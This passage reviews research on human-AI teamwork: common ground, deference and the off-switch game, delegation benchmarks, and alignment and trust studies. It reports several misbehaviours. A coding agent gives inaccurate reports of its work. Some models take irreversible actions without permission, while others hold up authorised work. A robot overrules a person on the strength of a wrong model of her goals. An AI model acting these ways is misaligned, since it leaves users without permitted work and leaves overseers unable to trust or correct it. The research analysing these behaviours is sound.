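Poelitz and colleagues tested whether people and a language model could build common ground, the knowledge that two partners share and know they share. One partner, the helper, saw a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the worker, had to recreate it from a set of 24 pieces, many of them similar, by following the helper's written instructions. In the shared-view condition, the helper also received snapshots of the worker's progress.

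Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1 on a practice puzzle and four more puzzles. Half of them had the shared view, and each half had ten helpers and ten workers. The puzzles reused the same pieces in different patterns, so pairs could develop short names for the pieces and improve.

Pairs with a shared view completed significantly more puzzles exactly right than pairs without one, but neither group became more accurate with practice. Human pairs in earlier studies made up for the lack of a shared view by talking and checking more. The human-model pairs used about the same number of words in both conditions, but asked for clarification and corrected misunderstandings less often without the shared view. In one exchange, when a person asked whether a placement was right, the model replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went straight on to the next piece.

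Some people adapted to the model's language. When the model acted as the worker, it referred to pieces by identification number, and they began to do the same. But two partners can use the same words without understanding each other, so the benchmark also checks whether they built the right pattern.

GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and Poelitz and colleagues caution that other models may behave differently. The most important result for the search task is that partners checked less when they had less evidence of what the other was doing. A searcher who can't see which scan the machine is using may not think to ask. Displaying the scan and its time would help, and so would a rule requiring read-back when either partner can't see what the other sees.

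### Asking people about their machine partner

Questionnaires are easier to run, but they measure how people perceive the cooperation. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed two questionnaires with 409 participants in three studies. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 items about the partner, such as whether it made clear what it wanted to achieve. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine items about the team, the partner's contribution and the person's own contribution. People rate each item from 1 to 6.

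In the first study, 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. On average, they rated the cooperativity of human partners at 4.1, a program with rules drawn from human play at 3.7, and a program trained by playing with the rule-based one at 2.4. The scale can therefore distinguish partners that people find easy to read from those they find hard to read. The researchers told participants who their partner was before collecting the ratings, which may have favoured the humans.

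The second study tested what happens when a machine's actions conflict with the user's goal. It asked 182 people to correct factual errors in short encyclopedia articles, using four versions of a chatbot:

| Version | What it did |
|---|---|
| Focused | Helped to correct the errors and did nothing more |
| Augmented | Also added sources for the corrections without being asked |
| Conflicted | Also simplified the text, against the user's goal |
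| Failed | Didn't help to correct the errors |

Each person used every version of the chatbot for three articles. *Understanding successful human–AI teaming* (Attig, Winzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people judged the augmented version, which went beyond their requests to support their goal, to be the best. The conflicted version also took initiative, but people valued initiative only when it served their goal.

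In the third study, 133 drivers who used Tesla's trip planner completed the cooperativity scale. The scale remained reliable even for a tool that shows little initiative.

These ratings reflect only the conflicts that people notice. Users could read the simplified text, but a searcher may never learn that the machine used an old scan. The researchers also dropped the item that came closest to asking whether a partner could detect a mismatch. It asked whether the partner realised that "we had different approaches to achieving the goal". Participants were less confident about answering it, and their answers fitted poorly with the rest of the scale.

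People's ratings of themselves were even less informative. Hanabi players rated their own contribution between 4.5 and 4.7 whoever their partner was, but they rated the partner's contribution 4.4 for humans and only 2.4 for the learned program. A team relying on these ratings might blame the machine for misunderstandings that the person had helped to cause. The researchers recommend comparing the scales with objective measures, such as error rates.

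### Finding mismatches in dialogue

Analyzing dialogue could catch a misunderstanding in time to correct it. In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) studied 20 pairs of people playing a video game with no machine teammate. One player had written descriptions of the targets but a limited view. The other had powerful binoculars and relied on the first player's descriptions to find and photograph the targets. Each pair played four eight-minute levels.

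A language model tracked what each person appeared to believe and looked for four kinds of mismatch. Applied to the search task, they are:

- **Contradiction:** the searcher believes that door 7 is clear and the machine believes that it is not.
- **Omission:** the searcher saw a man go in, but the machine has no record of it.
- **Unsupported belief:** the searcher thinks she heard a voice inside, and nothing confirms or refutes it.
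- **False belief:** the machine lists the building as empty when someone is known to be inside.

The analysis found 1,447 mismatches, or about 18 per pair in each level, and omissions were the most common type. This suggests that asking "What do you know that I don't?" may be more useful than waiting for an open disagreement. In a human-machine team, the machine's part in a mismatch should be easier to check, because engineers can log what information it had and what messages it sent its partner.

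Pairs that averaged more mismatches in their first three levels tended to have more in the fourth, with a correlation of 0.56. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz warn that this may show only that some pairs consistently have more mismatches than others. It doesn't show that early mismatches cause later ones, or that either early or later mismatches harm performance.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked whether mismatches affect performance by scoring two teams on how many details of three targets they confirmed seeing. The team with fewer mismatches scored 8 out of 19, and the other scored 5. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz treat this as validation of their method, but two teams are too few to establish a link. Even if mismatches had no effect on performance, the team with fewer would score higher about half the time. The scoring also counted only what teams explicitly confirmed, so a quiet team could lose points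 for details it had seen but not mentioned. Scoring all 20 teams, with the photographs as a separate record of what they found, would be a much better test.

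## Deciding who yields when goals conflict

After the searcher and the machine have shared all their information about a door, they may still disagree about what to do there. They will have only seconds to resolve the disagreement, so the team should decide before the mission how the machine will behave when its assessment differs from hers.

### Comply, ask, object, wait or hand over

Suppose the searcher walks towards a door where the machine would send the armoured robot. The machine has five options.

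| Option | What the machine does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Goes along with her choice | She has the better information, or a mistake would be cheap to undo |
| Ask | Puts one question to her about what she wants | Her answer could change the action, and there is time to hear it |
| Object | Tells her a fact she may have missed, then leaves the choice to her | The machine has the better information, and a mistake would be hard to undo |
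| Wait | Holds back its own next action | New information is on its way, and delay costs little |
| Hand over | Passes the decision to someone else | The conflict is between two people's goals, or the machine can't assess the situation |

The machine should object more readily when the searcher wants to walk in than when she wants to wait for the robot. If she walks in and meets a threat, nobody can undo the injury, whereas if she sends the robot and regrets it, the team only loses some time.

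When a machine objects to a teammate's decision, it should tell her something new, such as "That scan is 20 minutes old", and say it only once, since repeating it would use up time without telling her anything more. If she still wants to go in, a machine acting as an adviser should comply, unless she would be crossing a firm limit that her commander set.

Sometimes the conflict is mainly between people's goals. The searcher may want to wait for the robot at a door when waiting would make the team miss the commander's deadline. Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023), in *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, argue that when the values behind a goal conflict, the teammates must negotiate or a higher authority must step in. They think people and robots can align their goals and legal principles, but people should weigh the values in a particular situation. On that view, the machine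 should leave the decision about this door to the commander and report the threat reading and the time left.

A person supervising an autonomous machine has a similar range of options. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that looked for a script in the wrong place, although an earlier search had found it. The agent later reported that a setup step was missing from a file, although it had already inspected the part of the file containing that step. A supervisor who noticed the first mistake could have taken control, checked later claims more carefully or let the agent continue. Closer checking would probably have caught the second mistake without the drawbacks of taking over.

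### What a question is worth

Suppose the threat probability is 0.5 and the machine considers it equally likely that the searcher's weight on health is 0.8 or 0.6.

| Action | Cost if $w = 0.8$ | Cost if $w = 0.6$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk in | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Deploy the robot | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Ask, then do what suits her | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

If the machine doesn't ask, its best option is to recommend the robot, which gives an average loss of 3.0. A truthful answer lowers the average to 2.5, so asking is worth up to 0.5.

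Suppose the machine has seen her refuse advice to walk into a building like this one, which raises the probability of $w = 0.8$ to 0.77. The robot is still the best recommendation. Her answer would change that recommendation only if her weight were 0.6, which now has a probability of 0.23, and the change would save 1 unit. Asking her is therefore worth about 0.23 units.

Asking also takes time. If the question and answer take one unit of time, the delay lowers the payoff by 0.2 for a searcher with $w = 0.8$ and by 0.4 for one with $w = 0.6$. At even odds the average loss is 0.3, which is less than the answer is worth, so the machine should ask. After the refusal the average loss is 0.25, slightly more than the answer is worth, so the machine should recommend the robot without asking. At readings of 0.1 or 0.9 the question is worth nothing, because both possible searchers would make the same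 choice.

These averages assume that costs are comparable across the two possible searchers, so that a cost of 4 is equally bad for both. Their choices show how each person trades health against time, but they can't establish that the costs are comparable, because multiplying all of one person's costs by ten would leave her preferred options the same. Making the two weights add up to 1 is only a convention, and it can affect the result. Under that convention, a machine that gives the two searchers even odds should ask if the exchange takes less than about 1.7 units of time. If the designer instead assumes that a unit of time is equally bad for both searchers, the limit falls to 1.25, and the machine should no longer ask a question that takes 1.5 units.

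### Why an unsure machine has reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same reasoning to argue that machines should let people stop them. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is.

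Let $U$ be the value of the action to her, and let switching off be worth 0. If she always chooses in her own interest, she allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting is then at least as good as the better of the other two options:

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

A robot gains by waiting for its human teammate whenever it is unsure whether an action would help or harm her. If it is certain of her goals, it gains nothing by waiting and loses something each time she stops it by mistake.

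Suppose the machine in the search task controls the armoured robot, and walking in is worth 0. At a threat probability of 0.5, sending the robot is worth 2 if the searcher's weight is 0.8 and −1 if it is 0.6. If the two weights are equally likely, sending the robot at once is worth 0.5 on average. Proposing it and waiting for her approval is worth 1, because she blocks it if her weight is 0.6. This gain of 0.5 is again the value of the question, since her approval or veto answers it.

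The usual reply is that people make mistakes. Suppose she chooses noisily, as in the earlier inference example with $\kappa = 1$. She then approves the robot with probability 0.88 if her weight is 0.8 and 0.27 if it is 0.6.

| What the machine knows | Send at once | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| After one refusal of advice to walk in | 1.30 | 1.53 | 1.29 |

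At even odds, the machine should still wait for her approval. After one refusal, it does very slightly better by sending the robot without it, because the machine is now fairly sure what she wants and she might veto the robot by accident.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. Making a machine uncertain about everything would not repair the argument, because a machine that is much less sure of a person's goals than its evidence warrants will defer to her but be of little use.

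### Obedience when the machine's model is wrong

The table might suggest that a machine should start overruling the searcher once it has watched her for a while. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved a version of this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* If a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers her goals from her orders and acts on its best estimate does better on average than one that always obeys, but only because it sometimes disobeys.

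The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what people care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out something the person cared about obeyed too little, while one whose model included irrelevant factors obeyed more. Suppose the searcher refuses the armoured robot at a reading of 0.9 because it would terrify the children she can hear inside. A machine whose model includes only health and time would treat her refusal as a mistake and might send the robot anyway.

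Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now. A robot that chooses the goals that best explain a person's orders should follow nearly any first order she gives, because some set of goals will usually explain it. The paper suggests that if the robot can't find such a set, its model is probably missing something and it should obey.

That policy also seems right for the searcher's machine. After one refusal, its advantage from acting alone was about 0.01, and that figure depends on a guess about how often she errs. Deference may also have a basis other than uncertainty about goals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Nayebi that gets a machine to defer by ranking its objectives in strict order, so the machine doesn't have to remain unsure of what people want.

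### Who has the better information

The off-switch game also assumes that the person has all the information the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the shared goals. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user can see which version of the operating system her computer runs, and only the assistant can see which version the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

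| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Her computer runs the old version** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Her computer runs the new version** | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the human's best policy is to refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Old code at worst fails harmlessly, so letting her veto it without seeing it does more harm than good.

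Garber and colleagues proved that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision alone. If the searcher has read the drone's scan and has also seen a man slip inside, she should decide. If she tells the machine about the man, it could decide equally well, provided it shares her goals. When each side knows something the other doesn't, the results are less intuitive, because giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make it optimal for the machine to defer less often. The proofs also assume that she never errs and that consulting her has no drawbacks, which is rarely true at a door.

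In practice, the searcher knows her goals better, and the machine may know more about its sensors. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models this situation as a game in which only the person knows what she wants and only the machine knows how good its proposals are, so the machine chooses whether to defer and the person chooses whether to override.

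### When to delegate despite different goals

The searcher could avoid arguments at the door by delegating the choice to the machine before the mission. In the decision-theoretic account by Herrmann and colleagues, whether to delegate depends on how closely the machine's values match hers, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the range of actions and situations open to it.

Delegating every possible decision to a machine would take more trust than most people have in their doctor. Even if the machine shared a person's values, whenever she learned that it expected a result to be worth at least a certain amount, she would have to expect that too. If their values might differ, she would also have to agree with its ranking of any two actions once she learned how it decides.

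To delegate one kind of decision to Bob, Alice only needs to expect to do better overall. In one example, she can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She gains 2 on average by always opening it. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding, and if his payoffs matched hers, letting him decide would raise her average gain to 2.33. But Bob's payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher than hers or 3 lower, with equal probability. When he decides by that payoff, her average gain is 1.92, which is less than she would get by always opening the box, because his different goals outweigh his better information.

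Reach can matter even when beliefs and values are identical. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to the same three plus two better ones. Her boxes earn 0.67 on average and his earn 1.9, so she would gain by delegating to him even if he kept 1.2 each time. Reach can also do harm: a machine that can blow a hole in a wall could save time, but it could also kill someone on the far side.

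The account specifies what to compare, but the searcher would have to estimate the machine's values, its accuracy and the situations it will face. She could learn some of this by delegating to the machine and watching the results. Herrmann and colleagues point out that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise, so she should do it in rehearsal.

### The crew and the autopilot of Flight 140

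On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying the Airbus A300 by hand. According to *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, he accidentally triggered a lever that put the aircraft into go-around mode, in which it abandons the landing and climbs. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it and descend to the normal path. The first officer pushed the control column forward, but he also switched on the autopilot while go-around mode was still active, so the autopilot was commanding a climb while the crew was trying to land.

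The first officer's column moved the elevator on the tail to push the nose down. The autopilot compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a separate tail surface about three times as large, to push the nose up, until the stabiliser reached its limit. In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms on the column would have disconnected the autopilot, but no amount of force would disconnect it in landing and go-around modes. The stabiliser's position indicators were outside the pilots' forward view in a dark cockpit, and its audible warning didn't work with the autopilot on.

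By about 700 feet the autopilot was off, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. A system meant to prevent stalls then increased the thrust, which raised the nose further. The captain took over without knowing the stabiliser's position, tried to continue the landing, and then decided to go around. His goal now matched the autopilot's original one, but the extra thrust pitched the aircraft up so steeply that it stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

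The override let the pilot overrule the autopilot on one control surface but not the other, which was more dangerous than giving either of them full control. The designers had assumed that crews wouldn't push against the autopilot for long. When the searcher overrules her machine, it should stop all work on the old plan and tell her what it has already changed, for example that it has sent the drone to another street.

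More training would probably not have been enough. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) that training can prepare crews only so far for such situations, because stress restricts people's thinking. It recommended that the designers review the system with this in mind.

### Testing whether AI agents ask first

AI agents that send emails, delete files and spend money also have to decide when to check with someone. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten language models on 156 scenarios. In each, the model reads an instruction and a proposed action, then chooses to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, a user wants a downloads folder cleaned up, and the agent proposes either to move an image to the trash, where the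 user can restore it for 30 days, or to delete it permanently.

The models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. These figures are rough, because many of the scenario pairs that varied stakes or reversibility also differed in other ways. Three computer-science students also labelled the scenarios, and the models chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would not have.

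All ten models also stopped to ask less often when they did the work themselves with simulated tools than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of the drop may be harmless, because the models with tools didn't see the proposed action and could choose a safer one. Still, a designer shouldn't rely on a model's answers about what it would do.

Asking too often is also a failure. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) instructs models to involve a person only if an action carries a material risk, for example because it is destructive, costly or hard to reverse, and not merely because it makes a commitment. Pochampally reports that models in that benchmark wrongly held up authorised work far more often than they wrongly allowed unsafe work. Several models in DelegationBench made the opposite error more often. The wording of the question may explain some of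 the difference, since one model's rate of acting varied by 52.5 percentage points across equivalent versions of the same question.

The most useful result for designers is that three of the models followed explicit written rules with at least 97% accuracy. A team should therefore write down which actions need confirmation, rather than leave a model to work out that sending someone through a door is irreversible. Newer models may also need less correction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the ten models tested, to take potentially destructive actions such as unauthorised transactions.

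People seem to want confirmation most when an action is final and others will see it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students used an AI agent for five everyday tasks. They most wanted the agent to ask first when the task was emailing a professor (4.65 out of 5). Some students regretted delegating even when the result was good, because the agent had done something they hadn't authorised. Checking an assignment before submission had higher stakes but didn't provoke the same reaction. However, the agent only checked the files and didn't submit them, so the students may have been reacting to whether the agent acted or only advised.

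*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults, who often wanted an AI agent to do much of a task while they kept oversight or the final say. Similarly, participants in the earlier adviser study were reluctant to let even a well-matched AI act for them.

### Who answers for the decision

The inquiry into Flight 140 listed 12 factors that together caused the crash. Several were pilot errors, but the list also included the lack of a warning about the stabiliser, and the inquiry found that the lever's design and unclear manuals contributed to the crew's mistakes. In June 1993, Airbus had issued a modification that would have let a firm push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus only recommended the change, the French regulator didn't promptly require it, and China Airlines put it off until later maintenance.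 At least four of the 12 factors don't concern the pilots' conduct, although the FAA describes the inquiry as focusing primarily on crew error.

Having the final say is therefore a poor test of who is accountable. The captain had command of the aircraft but no clear indication of what it was doing. If the searcher's machine yields to her and she gets hurt, she is responsible for her choice only to the extent that she had the information and time to make it. The designer shares responsibility if the machine had a newer scan and didn't show it to her, and the commander does if his deadline left no time to use the robot.

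If the machine overrides its human teammate, it can't be held accountable for the result, since accountability is among the things Xiong and colleagues say machines lack. Suppose it sends the robot against her wishes and a casualty inside dies during the delay. Someone must already have decided that the machine could overrule her in that situation, and the team should name that person before the mission. If nobody will accept that responsibility, the machine shouldn't have the power to override her.

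An investigator will also need a log of the conflict that shows what information the searcher and the machine each had, what each proposed to do, which option the machine took and who made the final choice. The log should also show how long the searcher had to respond, because an approval given in one second is weak evidence that she considered the risk.

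## Testing whether alignment improves trust, delegation and performance

Interviewing the searcher, learning from her choices and adjusting the machine's weights are worth the effort if she then trusts the machine when she should, delegates the right decisions to it, and searches the street with fewer injuries or less delay. Several experiments have linked alignment to trust and delegation, but there is much less evidence that it improves a team's performance.

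### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares a machine that shares the person's priorities with one that has different priorities. Using a machine that has no information about the person as the comparison makes the test weaker, because that machine will sometimes match the person's priorities by chance.

The two machines must also be equally competent. If the misaligned machine misreads the drone's scans, participants may reject its advice only because of those errors. People can also mistake different priorities for incompetence. A machine that weights health and time equally never recommends the armoured robot, and a searcher who keeps getting hurt by following its advice may conclude that it is broken.

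Agreement rises whenever a machine adopts a person's priorities, so the researcher has to measure the outcome separately. If the machine's weight on health goes from 0.6 to the searcher's own 0.8, it starts recommending the robot at readings of 0.5. They then agree more often, but she is no safer because she was going to use the robot at those readings anyway.

The score also depends on whose priorities the researcher uses. If the researcher uses the searcher's own weights, an aligned machine has an advantage because its advice is based on those same weights. Her commander, who wants the street clear by noon, might score the same mission lower. Reporting injuries and time separately would let each of them judge the mission by their own priorities.

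### Why misalignment matters more when threats are common

Bhat and colleagues first studied the building search in a simulation where the searcher's trust changed after every building. The machine's advice counted as a success if, given what was really inside, following it cost her no more by her own weights than doing the opposite. After $n_s$ successes and $n_f$ failures, her expected trust was

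$$\frac{\alpha_0 + v^s n_s}{\alpha_0 + v^s n_s + \beta_0 + v^f n_f}$$

Here $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ set her initial trust, and $v^s$ and $v^f$ set how strongly she reacts to successes and failures. The researchers took these numbers from people in an earlier experiment.

The formula explains why misalignment reduced trust only slightly when threats were rare but greatly when they were common. Consider a searcher who places a weight of 0.8 on health and a machine that always recommends walking in. This advice fails only in buildings that hold a threat. If she reacts equally strongly to successes and failures, her trust will eventually settle near 0.7 when 30% of buildings hold threats, and near 0.3 when 70% do.

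A machine that learned and adopted the searcher's weights kept her trust high at both threat levels. It had no advantage over a machine with equal weights when searchers gave health a weight below 0.5, because they were happy to walk in everywhere and the equal-weights machine already recommended that.

The simulation can't show that people lose trust in this way, because the formula assumes that they do. It does suggest looking for an effect of alignment in experiments where the town has many threats.

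### Twenty-four students and forty buildings

In Bhat and colleagues' experiment, 23 of the 40 buildings held threats. Students lost 5 points of health if they walked in on a threat, and the armoured robot took about 15 seconds to arrive. Each of the 24 students carried out three missions, with 25 minutes for each. They used a different version of the advisory program on each mission, in varying order, and nobody told them which version they were using.

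| Average result | Assumes shared weights | Learns but keeps its own | Adopts the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last building (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Choices that matched the advice (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Performance (0 to 100) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Adopting the person's weights significantly improved every measure in the table except performance. Trust in the other two versions was lower after the last building than on average during the mission, but trust in the adaptive version held steady.

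The performance score combined the percentages of health and time left at the end, weighted by the preference each student had set on a slider before the mission. For example, a student who gave health a weight of 0.8 and finished with 60% of her health and 20% of her time would score 52. The scoring therefore favoured the aligned machine, but the gain still wasn't significant. Scores varied a lot between students, with standard deviations of 14 to 19 points, so 24 people could easily be too few to detect a real gain of 6 points.

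Bhat and colleagues suggest that performance hardly changed because students could see the drone's reading and usually decided well without advice. The students made similar choices on all three missions, and only the adaptive version learned to recommend those choices. If the students were mostly deciding for themselves, agreement rose from 28 to 36 buildings because the machine adapted to them, and the rise is weak evidence of whether they relied on it.

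The students nevertheless felt that they performed better with the adaptive version, and they were less frustrated. These are benefits, especially on a long mission. But judging alignment by asking people how well they had done would have overestimated its effect on their actual performance.

### A good first estimate may be enough

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, by the same four researchers, includes this 24-student experiment as one of its two, so the two reports of it count as one result. The other experiment had 30 new students, and the program started with an average profile. Average trust for the three versions, in the table's order, was 0.73, 0.71 and 0.72. Performance was 61.5, 60.3 and 55.8, a downward trend that could easily be chance.

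These students therefore trusted the version that never learned about its user (0.73) more than the other group trusted the adaptive version (0.65). The comparison is rough because the groups were different people, but they came from the same university and did the same task. The result suggests that most of the benefit comes from avoiding badly wrong priorities at the start, which takes much less effort than adapting to each person.

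### A triage partner whose plan broke the rules

*Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators* (Lee, 2024) tested delegation with 132 participants, most from one university. Each played a doctor who could treat 13 of 20 patients. Every patient had 1 to 5 points each for profit, relationship with the clinic and severity of illness. Participants had to maximise total points while keeping relationship points at least 10 above profit points. For each point short of that gap, the clinic lost 10% of its clients and the participant's score fell by 10%. For example, a plan with 150 points and a gap of 9 would score 135.

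After choosing their patients, participants saw the point totals for a partner's plan, but not which patients it included. They could accept the whole plan or keep their own. Lee described the partner as either a person or an automated system, but had written all the plans in advance.

Of the 66 participants with an aligned partner, 39 delegated, compared with none of the 66 with a misaligned partner. The difference is large, but it doesn't show that people reject partners for having different goals. All the plans had the same total, and the misaligned ones missed the 10-point target. Participants could see that these plans would bring a penalty, so they had good reason to refuse them regardless of what they thought of the partner.

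The results for decision quality have a similar problem. With an aligned partner, 44 participants ended up with the best possible plan, compared with 8 who had a misaligned partner. But that was the aligned partner's own plan, so everyone who delegated to it got the best plan automatically. Before seeing the partner's totals, 10 participants in the aligned group and 8 in the misaligned group had found it themselves. The difference shows the benefit of accepting good advice, which always came with alignment in this study.

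Lee found no significant difference between human partners, who received 24 delegations, and automated partners, which received 15. However, the test compared only those counts, not the share of participants who delegated. If the 66 participants with aligned partners were evenly split, 73% delegated to the human and 45% to the machine, a difference that would just pass the usual threshold for significance. In interviews, some participants said they delegated to spare the partner's feelings or help the partner's career, motives that may not apply to a machine.

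The interviews also showed that 42 of the 132 participants had adopted their own goals. Of these, 38 put severity first, which lowered their totals by an average of about 7 points from the best possible 153. Several thought that severity should always come first in healthcare. The "aligned" partner shared the goals in the instructions rather than these participants' own, so misalignment may be why some of them refused its plan.

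A fairer version would first measure what each participant cares about, then offer two plans with equal scores and no penalties, one that put severity first and one that put relationships first.

### What military medics chose

DARPA's In the Moment programme comes closer to a fair test because it measures people's priorities before showing them any machine's decisions. McVay and colleagues scored each participant on the programme's triage attributes and identified the machine profiles most and least similar to the participant's own. Participants then reviewed decisions from machines aligned to each of those profiles and from a baseline machine with no alignment target, and rated their trust in each machine.

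Trust rose weakly with alignment. The correlation was 0.22 when the machines matched people on one attribute and 0.23 when they matched on several, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings (the correlation squared).

Alignment seems to have had a much larger effect on delegation. In forced choices between an aligned machine and the baseline, the people McVay and colleagues call "delegators" chose the aligned machine 85% of the time. A one-unit rise in the alignment score multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned machine by 2.75, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%.

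These two results are compatible. Trust ratings vary for many reasons unrelated to the machine, such as one medic's habit of giving everything a 4. A forced choice removes much of this variation, so a slight but consistent preference can decide almost every case. A correlation of 0.22 between machine and trust rating would mean that roughly 63% of people rate the better machine higher. The preference in the forced choice may be stronger than this because people compared the machines directly, or because the result leaves out people who didn't want to delegate at all, as the word "delegators" suggests.

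The 85% figure compares the aligned machine with the baseline, so it doesn't measure how many people would refuse a machine with opposing priorities. It also doesn't measure how many would delegate if they were free to refuse. When Park and colleagues offered that option, participants refused to let any adviser act for them in 37% of choices about personal matters, such as an apology, and 40% of choices about tasks affecting others, such as moderating content.

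Related publications suggest the same. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article on high-stakes decisions where experts disagree, states its main finding in its title. *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller step in the same line of research. Summerville and one of her co-authors also worked on the military study, so their paper isn't an independent check on that study.

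British trials in October 2025 could show whether alignment increases trust and willingness to delegate. Dstl ran them with DARPA's methods at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Medics reviewed the decisions of a lead medic who was either aligned or misaligned with them, and judged whether they trusted that medic enough to delegate. The lead medic was an AI, but participants learned this only after the exercise. Concealing this prevents a general dislike of machines from affecting the results, but the trials therefore measure willingness to delegate to a medic believed to be human, which may be greater than willingness to delegate to a known AI. UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* describes the analysis as ongoing, and Dstl doesn't appear to have published any results.

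Neither the American nor the British design can show whether delegation leads to better triage, because the cases have no right answer and errors therefore can't be counted.

### Trust, reliance and good results

Research on human-AI teams in general gives little reason to assume that more trust means better decisions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that neither trust ratings nor rates of agreement show whether people rely on AI appropriately, by recognizing whether its advice is right or wrong and acting accordingly. For example, a searcher who accepts all the advice of a machine that is right 80% of the time has a perfect agreement rate but catches none of its mistakes.

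Two better measures require people to choose both before and after seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often they switch when their first choice was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first choice when it was right and the advice was wrong. The searcher who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

A team should also do better than its members would alone. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teams and found that researchers examined performance most often. They cite a healthcare review in which AI often improved clinicians' work, but teams rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Kargarnovin and colleagues didn't combine the studies' results into an average effect or formally grade their quality,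 so their review is a better guide to what researchers have studied than to how large the benefits are.

If the machine alone would do better than the team, alignment might improve results mainly by making people willing to stop overruling it. That willingness would do harm if the person is better at the task.

This kind of harm is called automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

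In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of rounds and cadets in 3.9%. These percentages include rounds where the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Military training may explain the difference, but so might how the cadets were selected or the three years between the two surveys.

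The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This probably overestimates how often they distrusted good advice. The analysis includes about as many rounds as all the easier rounds with AI advice combined, so the figure seems to count rounds in which people already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, compared with 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as good calibration, but chance decided whether the advice was right under both descriptions. The cadets couldn't have known this, so it was reasonable for them to take the description seriously. Describing an adviser as "set to your priorities" could similarly make people defer to it more without making its advice more accurate.

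### How alignment could increase reliance on wrong advice

A machine can be aligned with the searcher's priorities and still be wrong about the threat in a building. Suppose its scan is out of date and it recommends that she enter without the robot, but she has seen signs that someone has entered and puts the threat probability at 0.5. If she gives health a weight of 0.8, she should use the robot. Whether she rejects the advice depends partly on how much she has come to trust the machine because its earlier recommendations matched her priorities.

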